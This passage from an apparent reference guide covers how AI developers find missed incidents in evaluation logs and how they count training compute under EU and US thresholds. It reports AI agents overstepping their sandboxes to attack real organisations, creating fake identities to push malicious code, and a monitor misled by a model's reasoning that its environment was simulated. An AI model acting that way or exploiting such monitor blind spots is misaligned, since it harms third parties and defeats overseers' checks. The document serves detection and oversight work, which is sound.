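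The July miss was a coverage error, because the January transcript wasn't among the 141,006. Staff might have found the gap by taking a list of every evaluation run from the job scheduler or the billing records and marking each run as scanned or ruled out. Instead, the gap was found by luck, when people collected the same records for another purpose.

Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, about 3,400 times as many. It first searched them for signs of internet access, such as web addresses and public IP addresses (the numbers that identify machines on the internet), and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, about 2 per cent. Claude then reviewed the flagged transcripts. The scan found the four known incidents again and no other case of similar or worse severity.

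This was a serious attempt to correct the coverage error, since it went well beyond cyber evaluations. It still depended on the first stage, because Claude saw only transcripts with a sign of internet access. The phrase "similar or worse severity" also does not rule out milder cases. In a separate check of recent internal evaluations, Anthropic found several misconfigured test environments that models had made use of, but none of these led to a break-in elsewhere. Some of those runs might still need an entry in the register under a wide internal definition.

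Records held outside Anthropic were another gap in its search. *Deviant Machines* (Lemieux and Abouzeid, 2026), an academic overview of the year's incidents, describes tests that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, ran between 25 and 28 July. Agents built on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, and some agents created fake identities to persuade a software maintainer to accept malicious code. Anthropic's wider scan found only the company's four known incidents, so it presumably did not cover the institute's runs.

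The institute's ten runs in 122 are 8 per cent, while Anthropic's seven in 481 million are about one in 69 million. The searches used different thresholds, but the rates probably differ mainly because of the type of run. The institute ran only cyber tests and deliberately gave the models internet access. A developer with limited time should search runs like these first.

### From a flag to a finding

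A search across millions of records produces many false alarms. If the second reader flags only one harmless transcript in a thousand, people will have to check about 9,200 false alarms along with the seven real runs. At five minutes each, this would take one person more than four months.

Reviewers in that position may start dismissing flags too easily. Anthropic had this problem with its training environments. Automated monitors flagged flawed environments, human reviewers dismissed some of the flags as false positives, and the environments stayed in training longer than they should have. The company is tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag. An additional check that takes little work is to give a second person a random sample of the dismissed flags, without the first person's notes.

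Five minutes may also be too short. Each of the seven runs involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. In the Opus 4.7 transcript that Anthropic studied most closely, the model took 2,074 actions and came across the real company only at about action 1,816. Until then it had attacked the target its testers intended, so a reviewer who stopped after the first 1,800 actions would have found nothing wrong.

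Parts of a transcript can also mislead its reader. Anthropic tested whether its offline monitor, which examines stored transcripts, would have caught the first three incidents. The monitor consists of a Claude Opus 4.8 model with written instructions and a second filter. It would probably have missed the case that worries Anthropic most, in which Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. The monitor flagged only about 1 per cent of Mythos 5's actions in that case. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written in its reasoning that its environment was a simulation, which led the monitor to treat the activity as permitted.

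When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the instructions, tool calls and results, the monitor flagged about 50 per cent of the actions. Removing the reasoning from every transcript, however, would probably have made the monitor miss another incident, the internal research model's break-in. The monitor caught that one largely because the model eventually wrote down that it had caused harm, and the tool calls and results alone didn't trigger a flag. It is safer to run the monitor twice, with and without the reasoning, and follow up a flag from either pass, though this doubles the computing power needed and adds false alarms.

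A more sensitive monitor isn't always more useful. Anthropic's cyber classifiers, which block misuse of its public models, flagged more than 40 per cent of the turns in each of the three transcripts. But they also flag the opening instructions of an ordinary hacking exercise, so they would flag nearly every cyber evaluation, and reviewers would still have to search almost all of them for real incidents. Anthropic therefore doesn't use the classifiers on these evaluations.

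### OpenAI's log review

OpenAI's search for other incidents after the Hugging Face break-in covers around 50 petabytes of records (a petabyte is a million gigabytes). It uses roughly 7,000 Nvidia chips and costs more than $500,000 a day, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026). AI systems pick out possible cases, and human investigators examine the evidence. OpenAI expected the work to take months, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI alerts more than 100 groups about rogue AI agent activity*.

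By 26 September OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations. In early October its review was still running. The company expected to notify more organisations and had found nothing else as severe as the Hugging Face break-in. Not every notice means a break-in, because OpenAI also notifies an organisation when it can't establish whether the information its agents reached was meant to be public.

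A long review can delay telling victims what happened. In June OpenAI's agents accessed a New South Wales government website and non-public historical data on bushfires. OpenAI discovered this on 29 September and told the state government after a 48-hour review. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Agent Review Costs Over $500K a Day* (2026), which relays reporting by the Guardian, attributes the delay to the volume of data. A company can shorten such delays for the most urgent cases by first reading records such as those of cyber evaluations and runs that contacted government addresses.

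California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, and Inc. Russia reports that the lawsuit mentions at least 80 incidents, most of them not previously public. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the state's attorney general as saying the incidents showed a "loss of control". The figures of 80 incidents and 100 notified organisations are compatible, since one incident can affect several organisations. But without a shared identifier for each event, an outsider can't work out how far the two lists overlap.

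### What a partial monitor catches

Companies often read only a sample of their records to save money, as Anthropic generally did for evaluations before July. For example, a monitor might read a random 20 per cent of the attempts in a training run. It then has a probability of 0.2 of reading any particular attempt, and so of catching an event that happens once. If the same misbehaviour occurs in ten attempts and the monitor selects each attempt independently, the probability of catching it at least once is

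$$1 - 0.8^{10} \approx 0.89$$

Sampling works well for finding a fault that recurs but badly for finding a single serious event. Three of Anthropic's four incidents happened in one run each, and the fourth happened in four runs. A 20 per cent sample of runs would have had a probability of 0.2 of catching each of the first three and 0.59 of catching the fourth. On average, it would have found about one of the four.

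These figures hold only if the monitor recognises every event it reads. If it recognises half of them, the probability of detecting at least one of ten repeats falls from 0.89 to 0.65. The figures also require each repeat's chance of being read to be independent of the others. A monitor that reads everything from every fifth machine also covers 20 per cent of the attempts, but if all ten repeats ran on one machine, the chance that it reads any of them is only 0.2.

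A company can estimate the total number of events by scaling up the count from a random sample. If a 20 per cent sample contains six events, the best estimate of the total is 30, with a 95 per cent range from about 13 to about 60. A team that reads only the suspicious runs will find more events per hour, but it can't estimate the total this way.

Coverage figures also need a clear denominator. According to the newsletter AINews, which summarises OpenAI's account, OpenAI used a monitor built on its GPT-5.4 model to review tens of millions of records of internal coding agents. The monitor did not cover less than 0.1 per cent of the agents' activity, mostly in custom or local deployments. This coverage is impressive, but 0.1 per cent of 30 million records, for example, is still 30,000, and unusual behaviour may be more likely in unusual set-ups. The figure also applied only to coding agents,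 while the agents that attacked Hugging Face were running in a cyber evaluation.

### Sampling what the search rejected

Lawyers who search millions of documents for a court case have a standard check for omissions, called an elusion test. They draw a random sample of the documents the search rejected and have someone read it to estimate how many relevant documents the search missed.

If the reader finds nothing in $n$ records, the true share $p$ could still be above zero. The usual upper limit is the value at which a sample with no finds would have only a 5 per cent chance:

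$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a check of 3,000 records finds nothing, the limit is 0.1 per cent. Anthropic's first stage left about 472 million transcripts unflagged. If the company had read 3,000 of them and found nothing, that result alone would have been compatible with about 472,000 missed events.

A larger sample doesn't help much when events are this rare. If ten missed events remained, a company would have to read about 26 per cent of the unflagged transcripts, or 122 million, for a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one.

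The test is more useful for detecting a broken filter. If the first stage were missing an event in one of every 500 records, perhaps because it couldn't read one file format, a sample of 3,000 would almost certainly reveal it. The test also works better when the company divides the records by risk. Suppose 300,000 of the unflagged transcripts come from cyber evaluations. Reading 3,000 of those and finding nothing limits the missed events in that group to about 300.

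The reader of the sample must not share the search's blind spots. A model that mistakenly accepted during the search that an environment was simulated will probably do so again when it reads the sample, and so find no missed events. People or a different model should therefore read at least part of the sample. Even an independent reader will miss some events. If it recognises only 80 per cent of them, the limit rises from 0.1 to 0.125 per cent, or about 590,000 transcripts.

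### Known cases and planted cases

An elusion test measures how much the search left behind. Measuring recall requires a set of cases whose existence the company already knows. Anthropic's wider scan found all four of its known incidents again. Four out of four looks like 100 per cent, but a mediocre search could achieve it by luck. The lowest recall $r$ compatible with the result, at the one-sided 95 per cent level, comes from

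$$r^4 = 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad r \approx 0.47$$

A search that finds only 47 per cent of events would still find all four known ones about one time in twenty. Counting the seven runs separately would raise this lower limit to 65 per cent if the scan found all seven, but four of the runs were largely similar attacks on the same company and can hardly count as four separate tests. To show that it finds more than 90 per cent of events, a search would have to find 29 out of 29 known cases.

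Even 47 per cent may be too high. Anthropic designed the wider scan after it knew about all four incidents. If its engineers adjusted the filter or the instructions until the scan found them, the result is weak evidence of how well the scan finds other incidents. The four were also conspicuous enough for earlier scans to find, and events that those scans missed are probably less conspicuous.

The absence of new cases is stronger evidence. If five more incidents had been in the searched records, each as easy to find as the known ones, a search with recall of only 47 per cent would have missed all five with probability

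$$(1 - 0.47)^5 \approx 0.04$$

The archive therefore probably does not contain many more incidents of the same kind. The elusion limit of 472,000 was so high because it used no information about how well the search works. But the smaller number applies only to events that resemble the four. The first stage could have missed a break-in that left no web address in the transcript, and finding the four again does not show whether it did.

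Planting test cases gives a better measure of recall, because the company can make as many as it needs. Someone outside the search team takes transcripts of real incidents, changes the names, dates, systems and wording, and hides the copies among ordinary records. The team then runs its search without knowing which records are planted. If it finds 85 of 100, recall on the planted cases is 85 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 76 to 91 per cent. The central office keeps a list of the planted records so that none ends up in the real report.

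The results are more informative when the cases vary. In half of the 100 cases, the model's reasoning might wrongly describe the environment as a simulation. If the search finds 48 of the 50 ordinary cases but only 37 of the 50 with misleading reasoning, engineers can work on a weakness that the overall rate of 85 per cent doesn't show. Other cases could put the event near the end of a long transcript or leave out the reasoning.

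OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists tests of this kind. The company's monitoring has several layers, from probes that examine a model's internal activity to a human response. OpenAI evaluates the monitoring on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, and also audits current internal traffic. This combination is sensible because the tests can measure recall on events OpenAI already knows about or can imagine, and the audit might find others.

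Planted cases can't measure recall on kinds of event that nobody has imagined. Anthropic admits that before the incidents it had never tested a cyber exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within its permitted scope. Planted cases written then would probably have had the same gap. Planted cases may also be unrealistic. Anthropic notes that messages from supposed humans in its simulated tests can read as if a language model had written them. A search could detect planted cases by that style instead of by the event.

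Planting cases in the archive doesn't test for coverage errors either. Anthropic's July search could have found every planted case in the 141,006 runs and still missed the January incident. To test coverage, the company has to start outside its archive. It could ask an evaluator to stage a harmless event on the evaluator's own machine, such as a model contacting an out-of-scope server that the company owns. If no entry appears in the register within the expected time, the company knows that something between the evaluator and the central office isn't working.

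### Estimating the total from two lists

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching and marking some, releasing them, and counting how many marked fish appear in a second catch. This method, capture-recapture, also works with two lists of incidents. Suppose that a company's units report 30 events and a search of the logs finds 40, including 20 that the units also reported. The company has found $30 + 40 - 20 = 50$ different events.

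The log search found 20 of the 30 events that the units reported, or two-thirds. If it also found two-thirds of all other events, its 40 finds are two-thirds of the total:

$$N = \frac{30 \times 40}{20} = 60$$

So about ten events are on neither list, and the report is roughly 83 per cent complete. Because the counts are so small, the total could plausibly be from 50 to about 70.

The calculation assumes that an event on one list is no more likely than any other to be on the second. In practice, a conspicuous event is easier both for staff to notice and for software to flag. Imagine that 100 events really happened, 40 of them obvious and 60 subtle:

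| | Events | In unit returns | Found in logs | On both lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious | 40 | 24 | 32 | about 19 |
| Subtle | 60 | 6 | 8 | about 1 |
| Total | 100 | 30 | 40 | 20 |

The two sources are independent within each group, but the totals are still 30, 40 and 20, so the formula again gives 60 when the true number is 100. The company would believe it had missed 10 events when it had missed 50. The bias gets worse if the log team builds its search terms from the units' reports, because it will then mostly find events the units have already reported.

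The estimate can also be too high. If the log team skips runs that already have a ticket, the overlap shrinks, and an overlap of ten gives an estimate of 120. The overlap also shrinks when nobody matches two entries that describe the same event. If a clerk misses five of the 20 matches, the estimate rises from 60 to 80.

OpenAI's GPT-5.4 monitor shows how a large overlap can mislead. According to AINews, it found every incident that staff had reported, as well as others. This is good evidence that the monitor outperforms staff reports. Because the overlap is complete, the formula also gives a total equal to the monitor's own list, which implies that the monitor missed nothing. That estimate is unreliable because staff probably reported the incidents that were easiest to notice, which a monitor would also be most likely to flag.

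Independent lists are more likely to come from outside the company. Fortune (2026) reports that researchers traced OpenAI's agents to a dozen more websites. The evidence was on the sites and included nearly 30 edits on a chemistry wiki. Vanderbilt University's public statistics page also showed tens of thousands of requests for a single news page. The researchers didn't need OpenAI's transcripts, so weaknesses in the company's search wouldn't have affected their list. OpenAI could check how many of these sites its own review had found before the researchers published. If it had found six of twelve, that would suggest recall of about half for events of this type.

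Outside lists are also biased, because outsiders can see only what agents leave on public pages. Lemieux and Abouzeid warn that the public record of 2026 depends on what companies disclosed and what somebody observed. An event in a contractor's private account would be on neither list, so an estimate based on their overlap would miss it. Conspicuous events tend to appear on both lists, which tends to make capture-recapture estimates too low, so a company should usually treat such an estimate as a minimum.

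### Missing and deleted records

All of these methods need records, and companies sometimes stop recording without noticing. In November 2025 OpenAI split one large service into several smaller ones, and a missing setting caused one of them to drop entries from customers' audit logs, which record account changes such as new users and access keys. An unrelated fault had disrupted the monitoring, and OpenAI had no alert for a fall in the number of entries.

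Customers reported the problem in February 2026, about three months later. Engineers fixed it in just over two hours but could recover only part of the missing data. The lost details included who had made each change and from which address, which an investigator would want to know. OpenAI has since added a monitor that looks for unexpected drops in each type of entry. A developer should have the same alert for its transcripts, because a search of an empty log finds nothing, just as a search of a month without incidents would.

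Repairs can destroy evidence as well. When OpenAI's responders rebuilt the package store in July, they apparently also removed the agents' first message board. Before wiping a system, responders should copy it, even if this keeps the service offline for a few more hours.

Most records disappear because a company deletes them on schedule. How long it should keep them depends on how long events go unnoticed, and the 2026 incidents give some idea. OpenAI's timeline dates the agents' takeover of the package store to 26 June, nine days before responders found it. The other delays were much longer:

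| Event | Time until discovery | Deleted after 30 days | Deleted after 90 days | Deleted after 180 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover of OpenAI's package store | 9 days | Record survives | Record survives | Record survives |
| OpenAI agent in the Medicare portal | About 54 days | Record lost | Record survives | Record survives |
| Earliest of Anthropic's first three incidents | 85 to 114 days | Record lost | Uncertain | Record survives |
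| OpenAI agents on the New South Wales site | 91 to 120 days | Record lost | Record lost | Record survives |
| Anthropic's January incident | At least 182 days | Record lost | Record lost | Record lost |

The real delays are probably longer than the table shows, because it can include only events whose records survived until somebody searched them. The EU Code's requirement to keep incident documents for at least five years doesn't ensure that records survive that long, because a company won't know that a transcript documents an incident until it has found the incident.

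Storing every transcript costs money, transcripts may contain personal data or passwords, and a large archive is an attractive target for thieves. A reasonable compromise is to keep full transcripts of cyber evaluations and other high-risk runs for at least a year or two. The company can delete other transcripts sooner but keep a short record of each run, with its model, dates, owner and the outside addresses it contacted. That record would take up little space, and it would have been enough to show that an agent had contacted the Medicare portal.

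Scheduled deletion must also stop when an investigation starts. On 4 August 2026, a group of State Attorneys General (2026) wrote to OpenAI about the Hugging Face break-in and asked it to preserve all potentially relevant documents and data immediately. By then three weeks had passed since the attack, and nearly three months since agents posted their first message on the board. A company shouldn't wait for such a letter. It can suspend deletion for the affected systems as soon as somebody opens a serious entry in the register, and tell contractors and cloud suppliers to do the same.

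To find gaps, the central office can compare the scheduler's count of runs with the archive's count of transcripts. If the scheduler started 10,000 runs and the archive has 9,640 transcripts, 360 are missing. Suppose the stored transcripts contain nine qualifying events. If the missing runs were like the rest, they would contain about a third of one event. But runs often lose their transcripts because something crashed, and a model that misuses a server may well crash it, so the missing runs could contain many more events than that. The office should look for these runs in network and billing records, and list any it couldn't check as unsearched in the final report.

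## Counting computing power across clusters, teams and rented hardware

A developer reports its computing power as one number for each model, and that number determines which laws apply to the model. Like a report of incidents, the number looks just as plausible when one team's work is missing. The developer has no known total to check incidents against, but it does know how many chips it had and for how long, so it can check whether the recorded jobs account for all that time.

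### What each rule counts

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than $10^{25}$ FLOP in total to train it. The developer must notify the European Commission without delay, and within two weeks of the model passing this threshold or the developer learning that it will. Under the Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), developers should estimate the total before the main training run starts, since they already have to reserve the chips in advance. A developer whose estimate is below the threshold has to keep tracking the total through all later training. The notification gives the total to two significant figures and explains how the developer estimated it.

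The guidelines aren't binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. Their general rule is to count all computing that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities. This includes computing used to generate synthetic data (model-generated training material), unless the data are publicly accessible. Discarded samples count too, so a developer that generates 100 samples and keeps the best 10 counts the computing for all 100. If it builds a model by merging the weights of several others, it counts the computing used to train each one.

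Developers can leave out evaluations, red-teaming and experiments whose only benefit was what the researchers learned. They can also leave out the training of auxiliary models, such as the reward models that score a model's attempts in reinforcement learning.

California's threshold is ten times higher, at $10^{26}$ integer or floating-point operations. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the law in a public collection of AI legislation, the total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, more specialised set of data. The New York State Senate used the same threshold and nearly the same words. An earlier version of New York's law also required that the computing cost more than $100 million, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier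 AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), but the amendment removed that test. A 2023 US executive order also temporarily required reports on models above $10^{26}$ operations, according to Kimpson, Baker and Graham's *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026).

| Computing used for | EU guidelines | California and New York |
|---|---|---|
| The main training run | Counts | Counts |
| Later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Counts | Counts |
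| Generating private synthetic data | Counts | Not mentioned |
| Training other models whose weights go into this one | Counts | Not mentioned |
| Evaluations and red-teaming | Doesn't count | Not mentioned |
| Experiments that only taught the researchers something | Doesn't count | Not mentioned |
| Operations that chips repeat to save memory | Doesn't count | Not mentioned |

The states' most important omission is synthetic data, because generating it can take a lot of computing power. A lawyer could argue that generating a model's training data is part of the computing "for the original training run", or that the run starts only when the model begins to learn from those data. The second reading is closer to how engineers use the word "run", but it would let a company leave this computing out of the total even if it took place only a week before training began.

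### Two formulas

A developer can estimate the training compute from the model or from the chips. The first method uses the number of parameters (another name for the model's weights) and the number of tokens, which are the short pieces of text it learns from:

$$C \approx 6 \times \text{parameters} \times \text{training tokens}$$

Training a neural network takes about six operations per parameter for each token. The model first makes a prediction, which takes about two operations, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters then takes about four more. A model with 500 billion parameters that trains on 20.7 trillion tokens therefore needs about $6.2 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP.

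The second method is the formula from the beginning of this reference, $C = N \times T \times P \times U$, or chips times seconds times peak speed times utilisation. The European Commission accepts either method, or any other that the developer honestly judges to be accurate to within 30 per cent.

For an ordinary training run, the two results should be close. One common reason they differ is that many large models are sparse, meaning they use only some of their parameters for each token. If a model has 500 billion parameters but uses 50 billion per token, multiplying by the full number makes the estimate ten times too high.

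The first formula also ignores work that grows with the length of text the model reads at once. For a standard language model, this adds a share of roughly

$$\frac{\text{context length}}{12 \times \text{width}}$$

where the width is the number of values that represent each token inside the model. With a width of 16,384, training on passages of 8,192 tokens adds about 4 per cent, and training on passages of 131,072 tokens adds about 67 per cent. The Commission's test for ignoring this work compares the context length with the number of parameters. Any model with billions of parameters passes that test easily, so passing it is little reassurance for a developer that trains on long documents.

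Repeated operations have the opposite effect. Chips often discard intermediate results to save memory and calculate them again later. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) gives the example of a run that a company declares as $10^{25}$ FLOP although its chips performed $1.5 \times 10^{25}$. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) separates "model FLOP", which exclude the repeats, from "hardware FLOP", which include them. If the chips repeat every prediction step once, they perform eight operations per parameter and token instead of six, and a utilisation of 40 per cent in model FLOP becomes 53 per cent in hardware FLOP. The Commission excludes the repeats, so the ledger should record whether utilisation is measured in model FLOP or hardware FLOP.

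Utilisation is easy to get wrong in other ways. A cluster's dashboard may show the share of time a chip was active, which can be 95 per cent while the chip performs arithmetic at 40 per cent of its peak rate. The peak rate also depends on the number format. According to the figures that Kimpson and colleagues use, an Nvidia A100 chip can perform 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers and 624 trillion on 8-bit integers, so an entry with the wrong format can be out by a factor of two.

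The first formula is least accurate for reinforcement learning, because it leaves out the computation used to generate the attempts the model learns from. Generation takes about two operations per parameter per token. Suppose a model with 500 billion parameters generates 6.2 trillion tokens of attempts and learns from half of them. The formula, six times parameters times training tokens, gives $9.3 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP. Generating the attempts adds $6.2 \times 10^{24}$, so the true total is about $1.6 \times 10^{25}$, two-thirds higher. Both the EU's general rule and the states' mention of reinforcement learning seem to cover generation as well.

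Both estimates are worth making for every large job. They use different records, usually from different people, so a large disagreement often means an entry is wrong. Agreement is weaker evidence that the count is right, because neither formula can include a job that nobody entered.

### One model, four jobs

Suppose a developer trains a model in four jobs, on chips with a peak of $10^{15}$ operations per second. One team does the main run on its largest cluster. A second team does the reinforcement learning on another cluster, a third does the fine-tuning on rented chips, and a fourth has already generated private synthetic data for the main run.

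| Job | Chips | Days | Utilisation | FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main run | 20,000 | 90 | 40% | $6.2 \times 10^{25}$ |
| Reinforcement learning | 12,000 | 60 | 25% | $1.6 \times 10^{25}$ |
| Fine-tuning on rented chips | 8,000 | 50 | 40% | $1.4 \times 10^{25}$ |
| Synthetic data | 10,000 | 60 | 20% | $1.0 \times 10^{25}$ |

For the main run, 90 days is 7,776,000 seconds, so

$$20{,}000 \times 7{,}776{,}000 \times 10^{15} \times 0.40 \approx 6.2 \times 10^{25}$$

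The main run performs about $6.9 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP a day, so it passes the EU's threshold of $10^{25}$ FLOP on the fifteenth day. The notification would be due well before that, because the company knew the size of the run when it reserved 20,000 chips for it.

The model's total is close to the American threshold. Three of the four jobs add up to $9.2 \times 10^{25}$, which is too little to make it a frontier model in California or New York. Adding the fourth job, the synthetic data, brings the total to $1.02 \times 10^{26}$, which is enough. The states' incident duties therefore apply to this model only if the rules are interpreted as counting the synthetic data.

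Even if synthetic data count, a single omission can put the model below $10^{26}$. The central office calculates $8.8 \times 10^{25}$ if it never asks the team with the rented chips, and $8.6 \times 10^{25}$ if it misses the reinforcement learning. If the synthetic-data team reports only the tenth of its samples that it kept, the total is $9.3 \times 10^{25}$.

Even when every team replies, bad arithmetic can wrongly put the total under the limit. The four jobs used 84.5 million chip-hours, at utilisations of 40, 25, 40 and 20 per cent. Applying the simple average of 31.25 per cent to all those chip-hours gives $9.5 \times 10^{25}$, again under the limit. The average has to be weighted by each job's chip-hours, which makes it 33.5 per cent. It is simpler to calculate each job separately and add the results.

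No developer can measure its computing accurately enough to be sure that a total 2 per cent above the threshold is really above it. If the main run's utilisation was really 38 per cent, the total falls to $9.9 \times 10^{25}$, which is below the threshold. Neither state's definition includes a margin of error. A company this close to the threshold would be wise to treat the model as covered, since an unnecessary report costs little compared with the fines for a missing one.

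The EU's 30 per cent margin is wide enough to conceal a missing job. The Commission reasonably allows the margin because developers often have to estimate before training ends. The guidelines measure it against the reported figure. In the example, if the company left out any one of the three smaller jobs, the true total would be at most 18 per cent above the reported figure, which is within the margin. It would have to leave out two to exceed the margin, as the true total would then be at least 31 per cent above. A regulator that checks whether the total is roughly right would therefore not notice that a whole team was missing. A company that had forgotten the team could still claim that the figure was its best judgement, although one that knowingly left it out could not.

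The margin also matters to developers near the EU's own threshold. If the reported estimate is $8 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, the true total could be $1.04 \times 10^{25}$. With any estimate above about $7.7 \times 10^{24}$, the true total could be over the threshold. Such a model may also cross the threshold months after its main run, when somebody decides on another round of reinforcement learning. The company has two weeks to notify, starting when it knows that the model will cross the threshold. Teams should therefore enter large jobs in the compute ledger when they reserve the chips, not when the jobs end.

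### Balancing the ledger against capacity

The ledger contains only the jobs that somebody recorded. To find the others, the company can start from the total number of chips it owns and rents. If it has 50,000, they provide 36 million chip-hours in a thirty-day month, and each of those hours was either used by a job or left unused.

| Where the time went | Chip-hours | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs in the ledger | 27.0 million | 75% |
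| Idle | 5.4 million | 15% |
| Maintenance | 1.8 million | 5% |
| Unaccounted for | 1.8 million | 5% |
| Available | 36.0 million | 100% |

The company finds the unaccounted hours by subtraction. If the chips were computing at 40 per cent of peak during that time, they performed

$$1.8 \times 10^6 \times 3{,}600 \times 10^{15} \times 0.40 \approx 2.6 \times 10^{24} \text{ FLOP}$$

This gap is under 3 per cent of California's threshold, but 26 times the $10^{23}$ FLOP that the Commission uses as a sign that a model is general-purpose. If the same gap appears every month, it adds up to just over $10^{25}$ FLOP in four months.

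Most gaps will have ordinary explanations. Logs round times up or down, a crashed scheduler loses its records, and researchers sometimes log in to a machine directly without submitting a job. The pattern of missing hours helps to identify the cause. If every cluster is missing about 5 per cent, the cause is likely to be rounding or a shared fault in the logs. If the 1.8 million hours belong to 2,500 chips in one building that were missing from the ledger all month, somebody was probably using those chips.

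The other lines also need checking, because wrong categories make the balance unreliable. "Idle" may mean that the chips were drawing little power, or only that the scheduler hadn't given them a job. In the second case, they could still have been running something, and 5.4 million hours at 40 per cent utilisation would be $7.8 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, three times the visible gap. The company should measure idleness from the chips' own power or activity readings.

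The total for rented chips has to come from a separate source, the supplier's invoices. The fine-tuning job in the example should appear there as 9.6 million chip-hours. If the invoices show 11 million, the extra 1.4 million may come from chips that the company reserved but didn't use, or from a job that the team forgot to record. An invoice from a supplier that isn't in the ledger indicates a coverage error, which the finance department can find without knowing anything about AI.

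Nuclear inspectors have used a calculation of this kind for decades. For a plant that handles plutonium, they take the opening stock, add what arrived, subtract what left and compare the result with the stock that is there. The difference is called the "material unaccounted for". It is rarely zero, because scales and chemical analyses are imprecise, so the inspectors check whether it is larger than the known errors could explain. A developer can apply the same test to computing power. If somebody traced earlier monthly gaps of about 1 per cent of capacity to rounding, a gap of 5 per cent needs an investigation.

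The parallel fails in three important ways. An inspector who doubts a figure for plutonium can weigh it again, but nobody can re-measure a past chip-hour, so the only evidence of how it was used is the record made at the time. Chip-hours are also a less consistent unit than kilograms, because an hour on the same chip can produce very different amounts of computing. And inspectors bring their own instruments to a nuclear plant, whereas a developer's logs come from software that the developer controls. The balance is therefore a good way for an honest company to find its own omissions, but a much poorer way to catch a dishonest company.

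### Failed runs, wrong labels and double entries

A balanced ledger shows that the company has recorded its jobs. It can still assign them to the wrong model, or to none.

Large runs often fail. Suppose the main run crashes on day 40 and the team restarts it from a copy of the weights saved on day 35. The five lost days used about $3.5 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP. If those days are among the 90 in the example and don't count, the total with synthetic data falls to $9.8 \times 10^{25}$, under the American threshold. The Commission counts computing that contributed to the model's capabilities, and these five days arguably didn't, because the team discarded their results. But the only failures the guidelines explicitly exclude are failed experiments in synthetic data. The American laws count the computing for the "training run", and a run that crashed and restarted is arguably still one run. The ledger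 should record lost time on a separate line, so that the office can calculate the total either way and explain its choice.

Under the EU's guidelines, a company can leave an abandoned training run out of its computing total if it starts again from nothing, because only the researchers learned from the first attempt. If the second attempt starts from the first one's weights, the first attempt counts in full, even if people call it a failure.

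For the same reason, a label that was right when somebody wrote it can become wrong. Suppose a researcher starts a job as an exploratory experiment, which the EU excludes, and two months later another team uses the weights in the final model. The job now counts, but the ledger still lists it as an experiment. Balancing the ledger against capacity can't reveal this compute version of a detection error, because all the chip-hours are recorded.

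The better check works backwards from the finished model. Training software usually saves the weights at intervals, and each saved file comes from a particular job. The office can trace the released model to the file it came from, then to the file before that, until it reaches the start of the main run. It then traces each synthetic dataset in the training data to the job that generated it. Any job in either chain belongs in the total, whatever its label. Teams need some discipline to keep these records intact, since copying a file by hand can break the chain. But the office needs little help from the people who ran the jobs, who may have left by then.

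The office may count the rented job twice if it appears both in the team's return and in the list that the office compiled from invoices. The total without synthetic data would then become $1.05 \times 10^{26}$, and the model would seem to have passed the American threshold when it had not. A scheduler may also cause double counting by recording both a large job and the smaller jobs inside it. Giving every job a single identifier that also appears on the supplier's invoice prevents most double counting. Where that isn't possible, the number of chips and the start and end times are usually enough to identify duplicate entries.

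Some double counting is correct. If one set of synthetic data is used to train three models, all the computing used to produce it contributed to each model, so under the EU's general rule each model's total should include the full amount. The three totals then add up to more computing than the company's chips performed. An office that divides the amount by three to avoid this would understate the computing behind every model. It should instead keep the model totals separate from the company-wide balance, which counts each chip-hour once.

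### Distillation and shared base models

In distillation, a developer trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one. The smaller model can become nearly as capable with far less computing of its own, so distillation is hard to handle with any rule based on FLOP.

When a developer trains a small model on a larger model's outputs, the European Commission lets it leave out the computing power used to train the larger model. The developer must still count the computing power used to generate the outputs if they are private synthetic data. Suppose a company spent $10^{26}$ FLOP on training a large model, $3 \times 10^{24}$ on generating private examples with it, and $5 \times 10^{24}$ on training a small model with those examples. The small model's total is $8 \times 10^{24}$, so the EU doesn't presume that it poses systemic risk. Cooley reports that New York's original law would have covered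 models distilled from a frontier model, but that the legislature removed that clause together with the cost test.

There is a fair argument for leaving the larger model's computing out of the smaller model's total. If it counted, every small model that learned from the larger one would be over the threshold, including a speech-recognition tool or a model for phones. A rule about capabilities would handle the dangerous cases better, and the Commission can designate a model as posing systemic risk even if its total is below the threshold. But the Commission has to know about the model first, and a developer that reports only totals gives it no reason to look. Developers could help by recording the larger model's name beside the smaller one's total, which would take almost no work and leave the rule unchanged.

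Companies also build several products on one base model. Under the EU's guidelines, anything a developer does to a model after the main run, or has someone else do on its behalf, is part of the same model, so a contractor's fine-tuning belongs in the developer's total. The guidelines are less clear about work that branches. Suppose a base model took $8 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, and three teams each add $10^{24}$ to make separate versions. Each version has a total of $9 \times 10^{24}$, but all the work on the base comes to $1.1 \times 10^{25}$. The wording about a single model could mean that the branches should be added together, but the threshold is meant to identify capable models, which is a reason to count each branch alone. The guidelines include no example of this, so a company in that position should ask the AI Office.

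Different rules apply when a firm modifies another company's model. In the EU, the firm becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. In its *General FAQ*, the European Commission says it expects this only in exceptional cases and that the firm has to document only what it changed. But if the original is a model with systemic risk, so is the modified one, and the firm has to send its own notification.

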